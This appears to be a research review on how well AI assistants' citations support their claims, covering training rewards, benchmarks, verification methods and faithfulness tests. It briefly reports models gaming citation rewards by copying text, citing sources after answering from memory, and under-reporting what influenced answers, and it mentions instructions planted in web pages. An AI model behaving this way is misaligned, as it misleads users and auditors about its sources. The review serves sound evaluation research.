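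F1 combines precision, the share of citations that help support a claim, with recall, the share of claims that have support: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.6, F1 is 0.72. With a total score that weights F1 at 0.6 and formatting at 0.4, an answer with that F1 and perfect formatting scores 0.83. An answer with perfect formatting and no useful citations could still score 0.4.

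A language model judges whether each passage supports the claim that cites it. Its instructions count a statement as "fully supported" if "most information in the statement" comes from the passage. A sentence with one wrong date could therefore count as fully supported.

Models also learn to exploit such scores. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight model to search and write reports, with extra rewards for good citations. A model can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, since a source always supports its own sentences. To discourage tricks like this, the researchers had another model review the answers during training and write new scoring criteria. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 72 to 88 on a test of scientific reports that includes citation precision and recall. The citation reward was only one part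 of that training, so its effect is unclear.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses the missing steps that Buchmann and Gurevych observed. Its method breaks a question into the facts needed to answer it, and rewards the model for citing support for each fact and connecting the facts to the answer. But all these rewards are for support, so a model can still earn them through post-rationalisation.

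In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion weights, for a narrower task. They took passages from computer science papers, removed a citation from each and asked the model to find the cited paper. The model could choose from five actions, such as searching an academic index or inspecting a result. During training it made eight attempts at each of 350 passages. An attempt earned one point if it ended with the right paper and zero otherwise.

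On 299 passages from papers published in 2025, training raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7%, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model without this training, did best at 72.0%. Accuracy is the share of searches that found the right paper multiplied by the share of those in which the model chose it. Training raised the share of successful searches from 58.6% to 68.1% and the share of correct choices from 84.2% to 87.7%, so most of the improvement came from better searching. The model also improved by 11 points on biomedical passages, a subject it hadn't trained on.

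AttriCite can't invent a reference, because it can only choose from papers the search returned. But the score measures agreement with the passage's author, and authors sometimes cite badly or choose one of several suitable papers. Choi and colleagues also kept only passages whose missing paper appeared in a simple search based on the passage, which excluded the hardest cases.

### Pages that assistants read but don't credit

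An assistant can retrieve a page and draw on it in an answer without citing it. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, using about 14,000 answers from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers, from March and April 2025, came from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Perplexity's Sonar, all with search available.

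The logs recorded no web fetches for 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's. Sonar nearly always searched, and it typically visited about ten pages and reportedly cited three or four. Across all the models, 30% of answers had no citations, compared with 92% for Gemini.

Strauss and colleagues describe all of this as exploitation of the web, including the answers written without a search. That seems too broad, since some of the questions were about games and creative writing and may not have needed a search. OpenAI's logs are also incomplete, since about 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from them. GPT-4o appeared to credit almost every page it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that the logs left out pages it didn't cite. Gemini's 92% may partly reflect the counting method. Google's current tool delivers citations separately from the text, and if the 2025 version did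 too, a search for links within the answers would have missed them.

Newer models cite more often, at least in one large test. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports that only 7.2% of 112,000 responses from ten search-enabled models had no citations. The earlier figure of 30% came from different questions, so the drop isn't a clean measure of progress. More citations also aren't necessarily better ones. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that nearly half the claims attributed to a source may not be supported by it, even when the link works.

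In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtained a more natural sample by asking 613 people to donate their chats. The chats come from both older and newer models.

| Assistant | Search results per question | Pages cited per answer | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 4.0 | 13% |
| Claude | 17 | 3.5 | 20% |
| Grok | 41 | 0.7 | 2% |
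| DeepSeek | 14 | 4.9 | 34% |

A low share isn't a failure in itself, because many search results are irrelevant. It is more worrying that, for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had no support in the cited pages but did have support in a search result that the answer didn't cite. The model may have taken those claims from the uncited page or generated them from its training. Either way, citing the page would have helped the reader.

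Models still differ greatly in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models released in 2026, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. An operator who wants every answer to be based on a document therefore can't leave the model to decide when to search. Searching also didn't reliably improve the answers. On the prompts where each model chose to search, turning search on raised GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality score from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5, while Claude's fell from 3.4 to 3.3.

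Searching the open web also makes citations hard to reproduce. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, put 80 questions to ChatGPT 20 times each between March and July 2026. With GPT-5.5 Instant, a typical run found about 23 main candidate pages and cited six or seven, including some grouped under another page's link. Of all the pages it found for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs. When the question was in Chinese, about 70% of runs searched only in English, so the assistant may never have looked for pages the user could read.

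## Checking whether the cited source supports the claim

A citation can lead to a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim it is attached to. The only way to find out is to compare the claim with the page. A person can check a few answers by hand, and researchers use software to check thousands, but the steps are much the same.

### Checking an answer by hand

The checker first splits the answer into claims, statements that can each be right or wrong on their own. "Adult passports last ten years and child passports last five" contains two claims, and a page about adult passports supports only one of them. If a sentence begins with "it" or "they", the checker has to replace the pronoun with the noun it refers to, because "It lasts five years" can't be checked without knowing what "it" is.

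The person checking the citations then opens each link. She can usually tell a missing page from one behind a paywall, but software often can't. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a test of 14 models by researchers at the consultancy PwC, a program counted timeouts, blocked pages and pages that no longer existed as failed links.

If the page opens, she checks whether it covers the same subject as the claim, and then whether it contains the claim itself. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The page is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so the word "finite" makes the claim wrong. In official guidance, the detail that makes a claim wrong is likely to be a date, an age limit or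 the word "unless".

A page that doesn't mention something is not evidence against it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, describes an answer from Perplexity about a gesture by Elon Musk. Perplexity found no mention of the gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made it.

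Even a page that contains the claim may be a poor source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats whether a source exists and supports the claim as a separate question from whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Someone about to change a medicine needs to know how old a study is and whom it covered. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) imagine an answer about inertia that cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script may explain inertia correctly, but a physics textbook would be a better source.

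### Citation recall and precision

To compare assistants, researchers turn these checks into two scores, the same citation recall and precision that developers use as training rewards:

recall = claims that their citations support / all claims that need support

precision = citations that help support their claim / all citations

When a claim has several citations, recall is measured against their combined text. Xu and colleagues trace this scoring method to Attributable to Identified Sources, a framework by Rashkin and colleagues. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used automatic versions of recall and precision in a benchmark called ALCE, which many later tests follow.

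Suppose an assistant gives an answer about passports with four claims and five citations, which a checker labels A to E.

| Claim | Citations | Do they support the claim? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult passport lasts ten years. | A: GOV.UK page on adult passports | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A child passport lasts ten years. | B: page from a passport-photo company | Yes, though the claim is false | 1 of 1 |
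| Spain can refuse a traveller whose British passport hasn't expired. | C: guidance showing that some passports last over ten years; D: page on the EU's ten-year limit | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| A renewal takes three weeks. | E: page on passport photos | No | 0 of 1 |

The citations support three of the four claims, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations help support a claim, so precision is 80%. F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 + 0.75), or about 0.77.

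Neither page cited for the third claim is enough alone, so the precision score depends on the rule used. ALCE counts such a citation if the claim would lose its support without it. A stricter rule, requiring every page to support the whole claim by itself, would reject both C and D and put precision at 40%.

An assistant can raise either score at the expense of the other. If it cited only page A, precision would be 100% and recall 25%. If it attached all five pages to every claim, recall would rise or stay the same, but precision would fall because most of the 20 citations would add no support. Neither score would show that the claim about child passports is false.

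Xu and colleagues also object to these scores because some sentences need no citation, such as one that repeats the user's question, does arithmetic on figures already given or admits that the documents contain no answer. In one set of answers, their human annotators traced 87% of statements to the retrieved documents. Another 9% followed from earlier parts of the answer, and 3% came from the model's own knowledge. A program that requires a source for every sentence marks an assistant down for saying that it found nothing, although a careful operator would want it to say so.

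The usual scores can also be too harsh on a page that supports part of a claim. They may count it as a complete failure, even though a reader is better off with it than with no citation if no better page exists. To compare automatic scores with human judgment, Xu and colleagues had people rate citations from 1 to 5 in answers by four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. On 1,000 answers, the older automatic versions of recall and precision had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.17 with those ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Xu and colleagues' own method, which gives GPT-4o every document the assistant retrieved and not just the cited ones, reached 0.67.

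That comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the human raters followed the same principles that Xu and colleagues built into it. A different recall score, also from GPT-4o, reached 0.53, so much of the gain probably came from using a more capable model to check the citations.

### Checking with entailment models

Many automatic checkers are entailment models, fairly small language models that take two texts and estimate how likely the second is to follow from the first. Given the sentence "An adult passport is valid for 10 years" and the claim "Adult passports expire after a decade", a good one should return a probability close to 1. Developers train them on pairs of texts that people have labelled. They need so little computing power that they can be run on every answer an assistant gives.

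A checker that works well on one kind of answer can fail on another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic checkers against human judgements of whether cited evidence supported a sentence. They scored each checker by how often it ranked a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so a perfect checker would score 1 and random guessing would score 0.5. Two of the datasets produced very different results.

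| Checker | Short factual claims | Long explanatory answers |
|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Entailment model trained on fact-checking | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck, a model built to check support | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| BERTScore, which compares word meanings | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Count of shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The general entailment model was the best of the eight checkers on short claims, but it was close to chance on one set of long answers, where even counting shared words did far better. Doubling the amount of text it could process didn't help. Length doesn't fully explain the result, because the same model was the best checker on another set of long answers. Ding and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

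A developer can't avoid the problem by picking the checker with the best average on published tests. When Ding and colleagues tried that rule on each dataset in turn, the chosen checker scored an average of 0.17 below the best one. Using MiniCheck every time reduced that gap to 0.04. On one dataset of questions from experts, no checker scored above 0.62, so no choice would have helped much.

### Checking with an LLM judge

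An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. To check a citation, software sends it the claim and the text of the cited page, with instructions to look for the specific facts, numbers and dates. The judge returns a 1 or a 0 and a short explanation. Judges handle long answers better than entailment models do. The judge Ding and colleagues tried showed no collapse like the one in the table, but it cost about 100 times as much to run and didn't always give the same verdict twice.

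Early results were encouraging. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes using GPT-4 to check whether sources supported medical statements. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for a task on which experts differ, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 errs more often by accepting unsupported statements or by rejecting supported ones.

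Leung and colleagues, from the same PwC team as *Cited but Not Verified*, examined those errors in July 2026. They generated a long report on 25 subjects, from calculus to beekeeping, and deliberately corrupted about 60% of its claims with a wrong date or number, a link to an unrelated page, or a subtle change of meaning. The report contained 624 claim-citation pairs. For each pair, the judge had to decide whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, a total of 1,248 decisions. Six models proposed the answer key, and a human reviewer checked every answer and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

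Eight judges were then tested. On support, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1, 0.75, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, 0.65, but the differences were within the margin of error. Opus cost 49 times as much per decision. On relevance, the inexpensive GPT-5-mini did best, with 0.91.

The judges' usual mistake was to reject good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the citations that supported their claims, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Judges seldom accepted claims that had been altered so the source no longer supported them. They rejected about 86% of even the subtlest changes and nearly all plain contradictions. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

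Errors of that size can change a headline. Imagine an assistant that gives 100 citations, of which 70 support their claims. With those error rates, GPT-OSS-120B would pass 38 of them and GPT-5.4-mini would pass 61. Both figures are too low, and a reader comparing them might think they described different assistants. Someone who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (observed share − false acceptances) / (1 − false rejections − false acceptances)

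Here "false acceptances" means the share of bad citations that the judge passes, and "false rejections" means the share of good ones it fails. For GPT-OSS-120B, the calculation is (0.38 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.47 − 0.02), or about 0.7, which is correct.

The correction works only if the judge's error rates were measured on material similar to the citations it is checking. Leung and colleagues' rates come from a single document full of planted mistakes, in which only 18% of citations supported their claims. A developer would do better to have people check a few hundred citations from her own assistant and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Even then the estimate is rough. If a judge rejects 20 of 100 good citations, its true rate of false rejection could be from about 12% to 28%.

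Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they can make the same mistakes. This limits how much it helps to ask several models and take the majority view. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 examples and found that the two agreed with each other much more than with people. On the decisions that split Leung and colleagues' panel, individual models matched the human judgement of whether the source supported the claim only 43% to 67% of the time.

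Some of the judges' mistakes came from their instructions. The relevance question asked both whether a page was on the same topic and whether it offered supporting information. Judges therefore disagreed about pages that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim, like the calculus textbook. All eight judges called fewer pages relevant than the human reviewer did. A developer can fix this by asking only whether the page is on topic in one question and only whether it supports the claim in the other.

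### How often research reports misuse their sources

In May 2026, *Cited but Not Verified* tested deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report. It gave 130 questions to agents running on 14 models. A program extracted the links from each report and paired them with sentences, and LLM judges then checked whether each linked source was relevant to its sentence and supported it. The table shows half of the models.

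| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The judges found support for only 39% to 77% of the claims made by the leading companies' models. A reader who skimmed the linked pages would have noticed little wrong, because nearly every link worked and most led to a page on the right topic. The three open models in the test did worse at an earlier stage, producing a usable report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

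OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as their leading models. It is hard to guess from this test whether the replacements cite better, because models with greater general ability don't always do so. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59% between versions 4.5 and 4.6.

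The true figures could be much higher than those in the table. The researchers calibrated their judge on 50 to 100 examples, but if it had the tendencies that Leung and colleagues later measured, it rejected many good citations. The method for pairing links with sentences was also strict. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence that had no link of its own. If the link applied only to the last sentence, the others would probably fail. Because the judge compared a claim with one page at a time, a claim that needed two pages could fail against both. In the passport example, this method would find support for two of the five citations.

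The researchers also varied how many times an agent could use its search tools, from two to 150. The share of GPT-5.4's claims that its cited sources supported fell from 79% at a limit of two to 46% at ten and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. The average drop was 42 percentage points, although the paper gives it as "42%". The links still worked and the sources stayed relevant throughout.

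The researchers attribute this to information overload, because a model with more pages to read is more likely to confuse which page said what. That is plausible, but the scoring may also account for part of the drop. An agent that reads more can write more sentences that combine several pages, and the judge would tend to fail those sentences even when the agent combined the pages correctly. Letting the judge read all of a claim's cited pages together would help separate the two explanations. Until someone runs that test, an operator whose assistant answers from a small set of official pages has some reason to limit the number of searches, and no grounds for assuming that a longer search gives better-supported answers.

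### Right answers with the wrong passage

Some tests require more than a link to a page. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, which averaged 41 pages each. Given images of the pages, the models had to answer each question and draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that contained the evidence.

To decide which evidence was crucial, the researchers hid one element at a time from a powerful model. If it could no longer answer correctly, they counted the hidden element as crucial. They also threw out questions that a model could answer without any document. To pass, an answer had to score at least 4 out of 5 for correctness. The model being tested also had to either box at least 60% of the crucial elements or choose evidence that an LLM judge rated at least 4 out of 5.

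| Model | Average score for the answer | Answers that passed with the right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered about equally well, but Gemini was more than four times as likely to also point to the right evidence. The gap was wide among OpenAI's models too. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-5.2 in this test, although GPT-5.2 ranked higher in *Cited but Not Verified*.

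Ma and colleagues conclude that models often reach a correct answer without linking it to its source. They checked whether poorly drawn boxes were to blame and found that slight misplacement caused only 1% to 5% of failures, while wrong pages and wrong elements caused 35% to 52%. But some models may have had a more basic problem with coordinates. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but drew boxes that were blank or cut off the text. A model that had found the evidence but misreported its position would produce the same result. Gemini may also have had an advantage, because a Gemini model helped assemble the evidence for the questions.

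A later paper, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), uses the questions about single documents to test a way of citing that relies on language instead of coordinates. It also separately reports the share of correct answers that don't cite appropriate evidence. This rate is more useful to an operator because it excludes questions the model got wrong.

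Finding the right page also seems to improve the answer. When Ma and colleagues replaced a group of documents with the one that contained the evidence, the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 53 to 67. A developer who improves search may therefore get both better answers and better citations.

### News and medicine

The EBU study was the second round of work that the BBC began with a smaller study, published in February 2025. In late May and early June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities.

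The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common: 31% of answers had a significant one, compared with 20% for accuracy. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

Gemini's 72% includes answers with missing links, not just wrong citations. 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54%, Gemini named a broadcaster as its source but linked somewhere else or not at all, so nobody could confirm the claim. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible", which may have led Gemini to name the broadcaster. But the other assistants received the same instruction and named a broadcaster without linking to it in no more than 4% of answers.

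Other faults resembled those that automatic tests measure. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited report contained no such description. It gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine sources for an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The rest included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Staff at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called references like these "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting anything.

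The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how assistants use their work. But their journalists were unusually well placed to notice when an assistant misreported their stories. For the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. All four assistants have since moved to newer models, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how they perform now.

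A March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University worked in the opposite direction, giving eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asking them to identify each article, its publisher and its web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. That is bad for publishers who want credit, but the test didn't check whether the pages a tool cites for its own claims support them. Those tools have also changed models since then.

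In medicine, the main test is SourceCheckup, which grew out of the Stanford work with GPT-4. According to Stanford HAI, the software writes medical questions like those people ask on health forums, splits each model's response into statements and checks each one against the sources the model gave. The first round covered five models and 1,200 questions. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that answers with valid links were not always fully supported in SourceCheckup's tests, even when the model retrieved documents first. This matches the PwC results, although the questions, models and judge were different.

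### Why the rates differ so much

These tests give failure rates from 15% to more than 80%. Assistants do differ, but much of the spread comes from how researchers count.

The passport answer's score depends heavily on what is counted. Its recall is 75% when counting claims. Counting citations gives 80%, or 40% if each page has to support the claim alone. Counting whole answers gives 0%, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. This last method lowers scores most for long answers, because the chance of at least one unsupported claim grows with the number of claims. SourceCheckup applies this kind of standard to answers it labels "fully supported", while *Cited but Not Verified* counts pairs of a claim and a link.

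Researchers also differ in how they treat missing citations. The broadcasters counted an answer without sources as a sourcing problem, which raised Gemini's rate. The program in *Cited but Not Verified* checked only sentences it could pair with a link, so an agent could avoid failures by citing less. Xu and colleagues suggest reporting two scores, one for every statement that needs a citation, which penalises those without one, and one for cited statements only. The first shows whether the assistant avoids citing its more doubtful claims, and the second is closer to what a user sees.

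Models fail more often on harder questions. The EBU found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Most models tested in *CiteVQA* did worst when the evidence was spread over several documents. A government assistant will get both simple and hard questions, so an average based mostly on simple facts would overstate its reliability for someone with complicated circumstances.

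Finally, researchers set different standards for support. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) reports a hand check of 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, a small and long outdated model. The cited evidence fully supported 44% of the answers and partly supported another 25%, so the success rate is 44% under a strict rule and 69% under a lenient one. In a further 11%, the evidence contradicted the answer. This is a much more serious fault than partial support, but a score of 0 or 1 hides the difference. Someone deciding whether an assistant is ready for the public would learn more from separate counts of partial support, no support and contradiction than from a single percentage.

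## Testing whether the model used the source it names

A support check compares a claim with the cited page, so it can't detect post-rationalisation, where a model answers from memory and then cites a page that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues would call such a citation correct but not faithful.

A reader who opens the link and finds the rule there doesn't need to know whether the model used the page or answered from memory. The difference usually matters to people who run or audit an assistant, because an answer from memory won't change when an editor updates or corrects the cited page. Checking the answer against the page would reveal the problem after the update, but not before, when the page and the model's memory still agreed.

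### Altering the page and asking again

The most direct test is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. A tester can remove the page or alter a fact on it, and the two methods can give different results. A model that knows how long an adult passport lasts will probably still answer "ten years" without the GOV.UK page. But if the tester changes "10 years" on the page to "12 years" and the model answers "twelve", the answer came from the page, even though the model could have answered the question without it. Altering the page is therefore a better way to predict how the model will answer when a rule changes.

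Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the alteration test on six small open models. They gave each model factual questions with five retrieved passages and looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

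Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for a model with 0.5 billion weights to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. Larger models may rely on memory even more often, but the researchers didn't test any. The four largest models they tested cited a passage for at least 89% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for their other claims.

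Removing passages and altering them can give very different results, as the 7-billion-weight Qwen model shows. It could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, so a removal test would have given little sign that the passages mattered. Yet when it received the altered passages, it followed them and gave the false number for 191 of those 220 claims.

The model sticks to its memory more often when the change is less plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, it did so for 4.6% of claims, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Real changes to official rules are mostly small, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for a government assistant.

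In about a quarter of its records, the 14-billion-weight model gave the number from the passage, added the one it had learned in training and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The researchers had not planned for this response. Such a warning is sensible when someone has tampered with the page, but an assistant could also give it about a genuine new rule if its model had learned the old one.

This test requires changing every copy of the fact, including those in passage titles. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles alone, so a model could receive a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" with text that gave the year as 2029. A model that took "2016" from the title looked as if it had answered from memory. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

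They also tried to detect answers from memory with entailment models, which did no better than chance. They argue that support checks are bound to fail here, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result. The edits had removed the original number from every passage, so the passages cited for answers from memory contradicted those answers. A competent support checker should have detected the contradiction, so the failure is better evidence against these entailment models than against support checks in general.

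The researchers got better results by comparing how likely the model was to produce the disputed number with and without the passages, since a number it would have produced without them is more likely to come from memory. But even at best, only 45% of the claims this method flagged came from memory. The method detects what the model knows, and as the 191 answers show, a model often follows the passages even when it knows the fact.

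### Planting words in the wrong page

The 57% and one-in-seven figures for unfaithful citations come from a different test. The tester leaves the supporting page in place, copies a few words of the model's answer into another page and asks again. If the citation moves to the other page, the original citation was probably based on matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan give an example in which a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

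In Wallat and colleagues' experiment, Cohere's Command R+ cited the doctored page 57% of the time when it was a relevant page the model had previously left uncited, but only 12% of the time when it was a random page. Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model and found rates of 9% to 15% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia content and 3% on one about other web pages. When they planted nothing in the relevant pages it had left uncited, the model essentially never cited them, so the planted words caused the new citations.

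These percentages measure how easily a citation moves, not how often the model answered from memory, because it could have read the answer in the right page and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the doctored page contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. That defence is weak in the Ledger example, where the planted fragment ends before naming a role.

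Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct final answers. None had clearly more faithful citations than the base model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

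### Removing random sets of passages

When a prompt contains many passages, a tester can measure how much each one contributed to the answer by removing them one at a time, but this takes a separate run for each passage. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate the results with less computation, including first using a smaller model to discard passages that seem unlikely to matter.

The method in *ContextCite* removes many passages at once. It first splits the prompt's documents into parts, usually sentences, and chooses random subsets to keep. For each subset, it calculates the probability that the model would still produce the original statement. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

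log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the statement. Each v is 1 if the method kept a given sentence and 0 if it removed it, and each w is that sentence's estimated effect. The starting level, with every sentence removed, is b. If keeping a sentence raises the probability from 20% to 95%, its weight is about 4.3. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter for any one statement.

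That assumption saves a lot of computing. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. The method identified the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer from only 32 random subsets of the text, whereas removing sentences one by one would have taken 98 runs.

The method can also find hidden instructions that someone has planted in a web page to control the model's answer. It ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the prompt more than 95% of the time. An operator whose assistant reads the open web could use it to investigate a suspicious answer, if she has access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

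Removing a page works less well for telling whether a fact came from the page or from the model's memory. When Abbas and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it did no better than chance. Removing the page takes away the evidence for one answer without suggesting another, so unlike altering the page, it doesn't create a conflict with the model's memory.

### When several pages contain the answer

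Removal tests also fail when the same fact appears in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. In its main sample from one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had a second copy of a necessary fact outside the passage marked as the correct source. For financial reports, which often repeat a figure in several statements, the share was 54% across the paper's two samples from that benchmark.

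The researchers then took questions that four models had answered correctly and hid the marked source, leaving the copies visible. Next, they hid every copy they had found.

| Model | Still correct with the marked source covered | Still correct with all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

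Someone who covered only the marked source would conclude that most of these answers didn't depend on the document. That would be wrong for 41% to 56% of them, because the answer failed once all the copies were removed. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and every prompt contained a copy by design. But official guidance tends to repeat the same rule on several pages, so a test of a government assistant could easily have the same problem.

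The random-subset method has the same problem. When Yuan and colleagues ran *ContextCite* on the text-only model, it split the credit among the copies, so the marked source scored about a third of what it would have if the fact had appeared only once. A tester might then dismiss each copy as unimportant.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, handles duplicate sources better than a test that removes one source at a time. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies it to dividing revenue among the documents behind a summary. A document's share is its average contribution when added to every possible combination of the others. Suppose the model needs at least one of two documents to answer correctly, and either is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley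 value gives each half the credit. Twenty documents have more than a million combinations, so the exact calculation is impractical for long lists, and the paper proposes an approximation.

An equal split is fair to publishers, but it doesn't show which page the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that covering one copy shows whether that copy was necessary, and covering all of them shows whether the answer depended on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model took the fact from. An operator who wants to know whether an answer will follow a rule change doesn't need that information, provided her editors update every copy.

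### Asking the model what it relied on

A user with a single answer can't rerun the model with different pages, as a developer can, so she would benefit if the model could reliably state what its answer depended on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can do this.

Each model answered a question that came with a piece of information pointing to a particular answer, such as a user's remark that he thinks the answer is X but isn't sure. It then answered the same question four more times without that information. The information counted as *influential* if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four runs without it. It counted as *non-influential* if the model rejected the suggested answer when it had the information, or gave that answer in at least three of the four runs without it. The analysis excluded cases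 in which the model gave the suggested answer with the information and exactly twice without it.

Each prompt also told the model to end with a line naming any information that its answer depended on, or "none". *Attribution* means that this line credits the information. The researchers scored the lines as follows:

omission rate = influential cases the model did not credit / all influential cases

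false-attribution rate = non-influential cases the model credited / all non-influential cases

balanced accuracy = 100% − the average of the two error rates

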